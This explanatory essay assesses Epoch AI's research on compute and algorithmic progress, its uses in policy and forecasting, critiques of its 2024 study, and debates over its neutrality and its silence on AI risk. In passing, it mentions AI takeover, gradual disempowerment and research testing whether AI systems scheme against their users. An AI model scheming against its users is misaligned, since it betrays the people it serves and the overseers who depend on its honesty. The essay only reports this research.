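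It is reasonable to guess that officials drew on Epoch's data when they set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Epoch estimated that GPT-4, the largest model known at the time, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a fifth of the threshold. If compute grew fourfold a year, a model would cross the threshold about 14 months after GPT-4's release. But 10^26 is also the next power of ten above GPT-4's compute, and officials had other ways to learn roughly how large GPT-4 was. The White House had negotiated safety commitments with OpenAI and six other companies that summer, and could have asked OpenAI for its own figure, which would have been much more accurate. Epoch's estimate could be wrong by a factor of about 30, so officials couldn't have used it alone to rule out that GPT-4 was already over the threshold.

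A drafting memo or an account from someone who worked on the order could confirm the connection Sevilla suspects, but he mentioned neither.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. xAI's Grok-3, the first model in Epoch's data to exceed 10^26 FLOP, came out the following month. Companies also had to report models they were still training, so the rule may have had some effect before the order was revoked.

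California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines the frontier models it regulates using the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the 2023 US executive order on AI, which has since been revoked. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. Because these thresholds are fixed, more models exceed them every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030, roughly doubling each year.

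Legislators need a published projection to debate such a threshold in public. But a small group of officials wrote the original order, and Epoch could have told them everything they needed in one meeting.

Epoch's best-documented work on the order came after Biden signed it. The order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as proteins. Epoch found that one protein model already exceeded this threshold, and that the order was ambiguous about models trained on a mixture of biological and other data. Both findings would have been useful to an official revising the rule. Epoch said it had "a direct impact on government policies" in 2023. It listed consultations, evidence to a parliamentary inquiry and analyses like this one, but did not name a policy that changed as a result.

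### The UK government's paper of 2023

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, relies on Epoch's work to explain why AI had improved so fast and would probably keep improving. For example, it uses Epoch's research to support its statement that training datasets were growing by more than 50% a year and its warning that developers might run short of good data. The paper reached governments when many were deciding how seriously to take AI. But it was not a statement of policy, and it doesn't show that any government acted differently because of Epoch.

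Published inputs let readers check such a paper. One footnote starts from a reported $50 million for GPT-4's compute, assumes that spending will grow threefold a year for another seven years, and arrives at $150 billion for a single training run. The correct result is

$50 million × 3^7 ≈ $109 billion

The mistake hardly affects the argument, because both sums are enormous. Readers can find the mistake only because the footnote gives the starting figure and the growth rate.

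The paper also cites two studies that Epoch's researchers had not yet published, one on algorithmic progress in language models and one on improving models after training. The civil servants must have heard about these findings privately. The early findings were rougher than the published ones. The UK government wrote that better algorithms had cut the compute that vision and language models needed roughly in half each year. When Epoch's researchers published the language study in 2024, their central estimate was a halving every eight months. The difference is within the study's margin of error, but over three years the slower rate cuts the compute needed by a factor of 8 and the faster one by almost 23.

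### Forecasters and grantmakers worried about AI risk

People who try to reduce the dangers of AI are among Epoch AI's regular readers, which suggests that the safety community is not united in wanting Epoch to publish less. Epoch surveyed its readers and printed some of their replies in its *2025 impact report* (2026). Luke Muehlhauser, who directs AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, wrote that the timing of advanced AI was a key question for Coefficient's grantmaking strategy, and that Epoch's reports had been "a frequent source of parameter value estimates" for its analysis. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, said Epoch was among the organisations he cited most.

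Muehlhauser's reply is more informative because he named a kind of decision and explained how Epoch's numbers informed it, but he did not name a grant that they changed. Coefficient Giving is also Epoch's largest donor, so it would presumably have received the same numbers if Epoch had published nothing.

Sources other than Epoch's own report also show its work being used. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), an episode for a general audience, lists the Epoch Capabilities Index and three other Epoch sources among its references. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to a summary by the science-communication group Globaïa, METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the index and included unreleased models. Epoch couldn't have scored those models itself, but because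 it had published its method, an outside evaluator could compare them with earlier models on a common scale. Anthropic also gained a useful tool.

#### The estimate of two to three days

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI could automate its own development, also uses Epoch's work. Its researcher Eli Lifland wrote in the survey that the group had used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the recent rate of software progress, an input to its "upcoming" model of AI timelines.

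The project's modelling attracted attention in December 2026, after Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wrote that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because other research would continue. He thought the project's modelling slightly underestimated the delay's effect.

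The estimate of 2 to 3 days can't be counted as a product of Epoch's openness, because it is uncertain whether it depends on Epoch's figures. Lifland attributed it to the AI Futures Project's own modelling, and the model he mentioned in the survey may have changed a good deal since then. Epoch has also calculated its index with a new statistical method since 4 November 2026. Even if the project still uses a rate derived from the index, that rate is only one input. Earlier in 2026 the project called METR's measurements of how long a programming task AI can complete the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

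### A public dispute over algorithmic progress

Sevilla argued more broadly that people make better decisions when they know more. This assumes that Epoch's numbers are right or that somebody will correct them. The best test of that assumption is the 2024 study of algorithmic progress in language models, because several people publicly tried to find flaws in it.

Anson Ho, Sevilla and seven colleagues gathered data on hundreds of models and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and training data become more effective at a steady yearly rate. The fit gave the halving time of eight months, or nearly threefold progress a year. The study passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

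#### Differences between developers

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that the study treated all developers in a given year as equally good. Some obviously have better methods than others. To see why this matters, he simplified the formula until it contained only data:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y₀) − βε

Here L is the model's error, D the amount of training data, Y the year and Y₀ a starting year. B is a constant, β measures how much extra data helps, and β_year measures how much a year of progress helps. The term ε is how far a developer's methods are ahead of or behind the average for that year. The rate of progress is β_year divided by β.

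Ho and colleagues could not observe ε, so they left it out. This causes a problem if ε is related to D, which can happen because a company learns from small experiments how good its methods are and then decides how much data to use. Suppose companies with better methods use less data. Models trained on little data will then do surprisingly well, so data will look less useful than it is and the estimate of β will be too low. Dividing by that estimate makes progress look too fast.

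Whitfill granted that the bias could run the other way, since the companies with the most data may also have the best methods. His evidence for overestimation was that experiments with fixed methods put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues had found about 0.04. On a first pass, their growth rate was therefore too high by a factor of about nine. If that applied to the whole threefold rate, annual progress would shrink to

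3^(1/9) ≈ 1.13

or 13% a year. Whitfill warned that the two results could differ for many other reasons. One of his sources for the figure of 0.37 was Epoch's own correction of the Chinchilla law, so he was using one of Epoch's published results to question another.

He also ran simulations using the dataset sizes and dates from Epoch's study. When he set true progress at 45% a year, the method's estimates ranged from 16.5% to 93% under moderate correlations between data and methods. He cautioned against taking the exact figures too seriously, but the simulations showed that the bias could be large in either direction.

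#### Where the gains came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce by experiment the gains in Epoch's study, which implied that language models had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. The improvements they tested, including the switch from an older basic design to the current one, together made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another factor of ten, which left well over 99% of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

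They found most of it by looking at larger models. Nearly all current language models use a design called the Transformer, which replaced an older one, the LSTM, from 2017. In the team's experiments, the Transformer's advantage increased with compute. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending these curves to the compute of 2023, the team could account for a gain of 3,360-fold, of which the Transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, that is

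ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 0.88

or 88% of the gain they could explain.

A forum post from February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses a thought experiment to show how this could mislead. Suppose developers switch to the Transformer in 2018, invent nothing else, and keep training larger models until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage is ten times greater at the scale of 2025, Epoch's method would record a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, although nobody had improved them since 2018. Data on large and small models from the same year could in principle separate the effect of scale from that of new algorithms, but compute has grown so steadily that the two are hard to tell apart.

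Some of the criticism pointed to faster progress. In 2025 MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The post combined Epoch's estimates of training compute with another group's scores of the models' abilities. It looked at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and concluded that efficiency had improved by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, including improvements made after the main training run.

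#### Epoch's answer

Ho replied to the critics in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives his personal view. He agreed that the assumption about equally good developers was "clearly false" and called Whitfill's objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". He also thought Gundlach and colleagues were probably right that a few innovations account for much of the measured progress, but he was uneasy about how far they had extrapolated to reach 2023 levels of compute. Their largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and 10^23 is a hundred thousand times more.

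Ho still believed progress was fast. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of two to five times a year. He thought better training data explained a large part of such gains. His best guess had risen to about tenfold a year, including improvements after the main training run, and he gave an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50.

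In the last endnote, Ho mentioned that Whitfill had found a bug in the study's code. Fixing it changed the numbers little. A new calculation with updated data left the central estimate at threefold a year but widened the uncertainty range. The original range, a halving every 5 to 14 months, corresponds to progress of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. The new range is 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

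Openness worked as a check here. An outsider found a bug that nine authors and the conference's reviewers had missed, and Ho conceded a serious flaw in his own paper. But the critics didn't agree on a better number, and the main gain was that readers now know how little they can rely on the old one. The correction came almost two years after the study, in an endnote to a newsletter, where officials who rely on the original paper are unlikely to look for it.

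The uncertainty matters to regulators because they can't tell from this range how long a compute threshold will keep a dangerous ability out of smaller developers' reach. Suppose that reaching such an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. After three years of threefold annual progress, it would take about 4 × 10^24. At the low end of the new range it would take 3 × 10^25, and at the high end less than 4 × 10^20, about 1/800 of what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

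Gundlach and colleagues' work is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that efficiency improves much more slowly for developers with little compute. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post for Epoch's newsletter, Josephson similarly found that the most valuable improvements take the most compute to discover and test. But Ho pointed out that small developers can also save compute by training a model on a larger one's output. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took 3% of the compute to train.

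### What a private briefing could have replaced

Epoch could have briefed most of the government and safety users named here privately, and it often does. In 2025 its staff briefed members of the US Congress and their aides, while the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office paid for consultations. If officials only need to know that compute grows fourfold a year, they can learn that at least as well in a meeting as from a website.

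A confidential briefing is less useful to people who have to justify their conclusions to others. Anderljung can't cite a confidential figure in a policy paper. The AI Futures Project lets visitors to its website explore what its model predicts under different policies, and they would have less reason to trust it if important inputs were secret. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI said in Epoch AI's survey that policymakers in Washington did not suspect Epoch of "motivated reasoning". Open data probably helps prevent that suspicion, since sceptics can check it. However, Epoch was late to disclose OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, so readers didn't always know who was paying.

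Publication also reaches people Epoch wouldn't have thought to brief. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a German policy organisation, wrote in the same survey that he and his colleagues had relied heavily on Epoch's database of computing clusters to compare Germany's capacity with that of other countries. Their report then informed conversations with senior German policymakers. This is still a testimonial, but the benefit would probably have been lost if Epoch had shared its data only with a list of trusted readers.

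The wider public's gains are harder to identify. Epoch AI counted 987,000 active users of its website in 2025, more than four times as many as the year before. But these figures don't show whether the users were voters, students or investors, or whether they came away with more accurate beliefs.

The critics of the algorithmic progress study needed the most detail. Whitfill used Epoch's data and code, and MIRI's estimate required compute figures for individual models. If Epoch had published only "threefold a year", they could have doubted the number but not shown what was wrong with it. But Whitfill's note appeared 17 months after the study, so Epoch could have held back the data and code for six months without losing much of this benefit. A similar delay would do more to reduce the usefulness of Epoch's records of new models and data centres, which officials need while they are still current.

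## Whether a small speed-up would be harmful, and whether Epoch can stay neutral

If someone proved that Epoch's research had brought advanced AI forward by a week, some people would call that a serious harm and others would be pleased. They could agree on what Epoch had published and what companies had learned from it, but still disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much its benefits are worth.

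### What a week is worth

About 60 million people die each year, or 1.15 million a week. If advanced AI eventually prevents a tenth of these deaths through better medicine, its arrival a week earlier would save about 115,000 more people.

But researchers and governments also lose a week of preparation. Suppose the chance that AI causes human extinction is 10%, and another year of preparation would cut that by a tenth, to 9%. Losing a week then raises the risk by about 0.02 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that means about 1.5 million expected deaths, 13 times as many as the speed-up prevents. Somebody who puts the risk of extinction at 1% would expect about 150,000 deaths, slightly more than the speed-up prevents. At 0.1%, the figure is 15,000, and the speed-up looks beneficial.

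All of these numbers except the population and the death rate are only illustrations. The number for preparation matters as much as the one for risk, because if an extra year of preparation would achieve nothing, losing a week of it would do no harm. If faster progress soon produced systems that helped with alignment, as Sevilla thought possible in 2024, the speed-up might even make people safer.

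The calculation also leaves out future generations. Michael Dickens, who writes on LessWrong, argued that supporting faster AI is very hard to justify even if the chance of doom is one in a million, unless people not yet born count for almost nothing. Under the same assumptions about medicine and preparation, a lost week at that level of risk would mean about 15 expected deaths among people alive today. The loss would outweigh the 115,000 lives saved only if future people outnumbered those alive today by more than about 7,500 to one, which is 60 trillion people. People who write about the far future often consider even larger numbers.

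Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, asked whether Dickens was assuming total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the combined wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. Nanda said he cared about humanity's future but rejected moral views that make it so important that present concerns count for nothing. Someone who agrees with Nanda could accept Dickens's forecasts and still support a speed-up that Dickens would oppose.

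Epoch's defenders can add that its research reduces the risk by helping people make better decisions. In the example, a week of preparation reduces the risk by about 1/500 of its size, whatever that size is. If better information reduces the risk by more than that, publishing makes people safer overall, despite the lost week. Two people who care only about extinction could therefore agree about Epoch even if one puts the risk at 50% and the other at 1%.

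Epoch would need to cut the risk by about 1/500 to make up for a one-week speed-up. Christiano thought a realistic improvement in people's understanding of AI could cut it by tens of percent. If the true figure were 20%, Epoch would need to provide only about a hundredth of that improvement. However, Christiano was guessing, and he was writing specifically about information on what models can do. Most of the documented benefits of Epoch's work are citations and testimonials, and nobody has shown that any of them made a catastrophe less likely.

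### How Sevilla's views changed

In October 2024 Sevilla told Filan that he was "just very confused" about how fast AI should advance. He seems to have become more supportive of fast progress soon afterwards. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum later recalled a January 2025 post in which Sevilla called slowing down AI development a mistake.

In his reply to Claybrough in early 2025, Sevilla wrote that he took the risks seriously and thought them worth investigating and preparing for. But he had grown more sceptical over the previous two years because of society's reaction to AI, his own part in several risk evaluations, and AI's development, which was more gradual than he had expected a decade earlier. He worried less about a violent AI takeover than about a few developers gaining too much power. He also wondered how people without technological enhancements would keep their wealth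 in the very long term.

He wanted AI to advance fast enough to benefit his parents, his friends and himself, and he would accept "a certain but not unbounded amount of risk" for that. He therefore favoured slightly faster development, though this made him very nervous because he considered his beliefs brittle. He added that he would especially like it to happen "in a less distributed way". This may have been a slip, since it is hard to reconcile with his worry about concentrated power, and he soon argued for distributed development.

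He was more definite in April 2025, after three of his colleagues announced Mechanize. In posts on X, he put the chance that AI would end up "net bad for humans" at 15% and said he supported faster development on balance. He expected nearly full automation of society by about 2045, with very significant benefits by 2030. He was not very worried about a violent takeover, but he was worried about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of the economy and public life. He also thought nobody was likely to achieve robust alignment.

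The 15% covers any future in which AI does people more harm than good, including ones in which everyone survives. Dickens believed, though not strongly, that AI companies' current plans had a two in three chance of leading to catastrophe. The two figures describe different events, so the gap between them doesn't measure exactly how far the two men disagree.

Sevilla also said he would not wait 100 years to reduce the risk from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knew would probably be dead by then. He would seriously consider waiting if it made the risk 100 times smaller, which would bring it to 0.15%. The first option would remove 14 percentage points of risk and the second 14.85, so someone who simply multiplied probabilities by harms would find them almost equally good. Perhaps Sevilla cares especially about getting the risk close to zero, or perhaps he was writing quickly. He stressed that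 he didn't think anyone faced such a choice.

#### Family and strangers

Sevilla wrote that for some of his older relatives, it might make a big difference whether AI-driven explosive growth came in 10 years or 20. Some effective altruists were disappointed because they think a person should care equally about everyone's welfare. Sevilla replied that he cared more about the people he loved, as most people do, but that this did not mean he worked at Epoch for selfish reasons. He said he had turned down opportunities at major AI labs because he thought his work at Epoch did more good.

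Jeff Kaufman, another forum user, could not recall anyone in the movement demanding complete impartiality. But a commenter called Jason thought people working on AI might have a professional duty to be impartial, like politicians, because they impose risks on others who haven't agreed to them.

One answer was that Epoch can hardly do anything that helps Sevilla's relatives without helping everybody else alive. On this view, he was giving priority to people alive today over future people, which is a common moral position. Jason pointed out that people alive today have different interests. Somebody over 50 might gamble on getting AI sooner, since they may not live to benefit from it otherwise, while a child has time to wait. A researcher who gives extra weight to older relatives therefore favours everyone their age at the expense of the young.

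This matters for the calculation because most of the 115,000 people saved would be old or ill. The 1.5 million lives lost would come from extinction, which would kill people of every age, and a young person would lose far more years of life.

### An argument about motives

Around the time of the posts on X, Dickens started a LessWrong discussion about whether people in AI safety really care about it. Epoch was one of his examples. He had assumed it existed to reduce existential risk, and had learned only that week that it did not. He called Sevilla's openness noble and said he felt bad about singling him out. He suspected that for every organisation as open as Epoch, at least three others were only pretending to care about existential risk.

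Nanda replied that Dickens should distinguish disagreements about facts from disagreements about morals. His understanding was that Sevilla sincerely wanted to reduce existential risk, among other motives, but disagreed with Dickens about which dangers were most likely and what to do about them. Nanda was much less sure that the founders of Mechanize cared about existential risk.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, did not think this was true of Sevilla. He thought Sevilla would continue his work even if it slightly increased existential risk. Habryka accepted that this risk might motivate Sevilla in principle, but he thought the evidence strongly suggested that it wasn't one of Sevilla's main reasons for working at Epoch. He cited a post in which Sevilla refused to endanger his family, himself and the current generation "for a small decrease" in the chance of AI going extremely badly in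 the long term. Sevilla had added that it wasn't his place to make such a decision for everyone.

Sevilla's defenders replied that a person can care about two things and still refuse to give up a lot of one for a little of the other. Hardly anyone would give their life to reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million, but that doesn't make them indifferent to extinction. Another participant found the longer post with the 15% estimate and noted that many people who worry about AI count gradual disempowerment as an existential risk, so by their definition Sevilla was worried about one.

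Sevilla's statements support part of each reading. He told Claybrough that he had co-founded Epoch to get evidence and clarity on AI and its risks, and that this was still a large motivation. But wanting to understand a risk is not quite the same as wanting to reduce it, and he never described reducing it as Epoch's purpose. Habryka was probably right that reducing risk was not Epoch's main purpose. He went too far, though, when he wrote earlier in the discussion that Sevilla considered the risk unimportant compared with almost any other issue.

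Another participant thought the question was slightly confused, because Sevilla and Epoch might simply believe it is good to inform people about something as important as AI, with no narrower goal. The participant compared this to giving money to very poor people because it seems good to give them more power over their lives. Someone who gives for that reason would usually be an ally of a donor who has carefully worked out how to increase human welfare. The two would disagree only in surprising cases, such as if the recipients used the money in ways that made people worse off.

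Epoch's critics think its work is one of the surprising cases where informing people does harm. The work also informs AI companies, and the critics fear what those companies will do with the information. "Informing people is good" is a sensible rule for most subjects, but citing it doesn't answer critics who have given a specific reason to expect an exception.

Sevilla's motives matter mainly for his future decisions, since they don't change the effects of a chart Epoch has already published. He might have to decide, for example, whether to drop a project that would help companies a lot but teach the public only a little. A director whose main aim was to reduce existential risk would probably drop it. Sevilla might not, and the rule he set out for Epoch a few weeks later would allow him to keep it.

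### What Epoch is neutral about

Sevilla has said that his views are not those of his employees or of Epoch. In June 2025 Epoch AI declared itself "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI will ultimately benefit society. It said it would continue projects that speed up AI or slow it down, as long as their primary purpose was public understanding. It would make no official policy recommendations, though staff could give personal opinions.

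Epoch AI's stated reason was disagreement among its staff and in the wider AI community. Its former staff also disagree. Marius Hobbhahn left to found Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems scheme against their users, while Besiroglu and his colleagues set out to automate work.

This is neutrality about aims. Epoch's rule doesn't tell its staff how much acceleration would be too much.

An organisation that is undecided about speed also can't assume that the effects cancel out. Suppose half its staff put the risk of extinction at 10% and the other half at 0.1%. By the earlier figures, a week's speed-up would mean a net loss of about 1.4 million lives if the first group is right, and a net saving of about 100,000 if the second is. Giving both groups equal weight produces an average loss of about 650,000 lives, so the organisation would have a good reason to avoid the speed-up even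 though half its staff favoured it. More optimistic assumptions about medicine could turn the average into a gain, but it would be zero only by coincidence.

#### Why neutrality might be worth the cost

The strongest reason for Epoch to stay neutral is that people who disagree about AI can use the same figures. Sevilla pointed out that *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid arrival of superhuman AI, and *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting a race to build it, rely heavily on Epoch's work, though he disagrees with the outlook of both. If Epoch campaigned for slower AI, investors and officials who doubted the dangers could dismiss its forecasts as propaganda. People who worried about safety could do the same if it campaigned for faster AI.

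Neutrality also lets Epoch hire people who disagree, and they are likely to notice different mistakes in a forecast. An Epoch employee made this point to casebash, who had written that organisations should be more careful about whom they hire as forecasters. The employee said it would be bad for the safety community to rely only on forecasts by "card-carrying AI safety advocates".

casebash replied that people should listen to the best forecasters whatever they believe, but that a funder has to ask a separate question. A forecaster can be worth listening to and still do more harm than good, in which case somebody who worries about AI risk should use the forecasts and give the money to someone else. This is a fair answer, although funders who all followed it might soon have fewer good forecasts to use.

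#### What the funders agreed to

Some of Epoch's early money came from people who wanted to make AI less dangerous, and they may not have agreed to pay for work that speeds up AI development. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that in February 2023 Epoch was raising money to cover its costs until September 2025. An organisation can honestly describe its views to donors and then change its mind before it has spent their money. The commenter suggested that if the donors would not have given to the organisation as it is now, it might have a duty to return the remaining money or give it to another charity.

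The commenter thought the donors had arguably received the forecasts they paid for, and did not accuse Epoch of breaking a promise. Others doubted that Epoch had ever been a safety organisation. But Epoch had looked for donors and staff on the forum, where readers could easily assume it shared their concerns.

The objection is weakest for Epoch's largest donor. Sevilla told Claybrough that Open Philanthropy seemed to fund Epoch mainly for evidence relevant to its thinking about AI, and that two of its senior staff had particularly praised the study of algorithmic progress. Sevilla had complete editorial control and had turned down topics that Open Philanthropy's staff suggested. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has remained Epoch's largest donor since Epoch published its statement of neutrality, so it presumably accepts the policy.

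People who donated only in the early years could not take that statement into account. Even if every donor approved, their approval would cover only how Epoch spent their money, but any danger from faster AI would fall on everybody.

### Silence about risk

When Claybrough complained that Epoch talked about automation without mentioning the dangers, Sevilla confirmed that Epoch's management had chosen not to discuss AI risk or work on measuring it in public. He gave three reasons, but warned that his colleagues might not endorse everything he said. The managers disagreed about the risk, which made it hard for them to speak for Epoch as a whole. They also thought the subject would alienate stakeholders who were sceptical of it, and that the evidence was too weak for them to be comfortable writing about it.

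Some stakeholders had told him they wanted Epoch to gain influence first and warn the public later. He was uncomfortable with that strategy and said they should expect Epoch to keep communicating about risk roughly as much as it did then, unless it found more evidence or better ways to analyse it. This was more honest, because an organisation that builds trust by appearing neutral and then uses that trust to campaign has misled its audience.

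Sevilla defended the podcast episode that Claybrough had criticised. Towards the end, the speakers discussed how biological humans might come to own a shrinking share of the economy. That could happen through an AI takeover or a peaceful transition, and Epoch had studied the possibility enough to be moderately confident in it. Sevilla preferred such abstractions to disaster stories that his staff lacked confidence in.

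Nanda thought this was fine because most listeners to such a specialised podcast already knew the arguments about AI risk. He would find it annoying and preachy if everyone who worried about the subject had to mention it every time. Another commenter agreed that not every episode needed a warning, but thought it would be odd never to give one, and that listeners might conclude they needn't worry if these well-informed people didn't. A third replied that plenty of other well-informed people worry in public, and that listeners who notice the disagreement will look into it themselves.

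Nanda's defence works for the podcast but less well for Epoch's wider audience. A minister or fund manager who reads that AI could soon automate much of the economy may not know the arguments about risk, and Epoch says it wants to reach such people. If they hear about growth from Epoch and about danger only from campaigners, they may take the growth more seriously.

In June 2025 Epoch AI promised always to share what the data shows "rather than tailoring it to fit a narrative". That promise allows Epoch to leave out a claim because the evidence is weak, but not to leave out a topic because some readers dislike it, even if the motive is to keep their trust. Sevilla cited both the lack of evidence and the fear of alienating sceptics, so it is unclear which would decide the matter if the evidence improved.

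Epoch could say more without taking a side by asking its staff how likely they think various bad outcomes are and publishing the whole range of answers, with their reasons. Readers would then see the disagreement among the managers. Sevilla has already published his own estimate of 15% on his personal account, but most people who use Epoch's charts will never see it.
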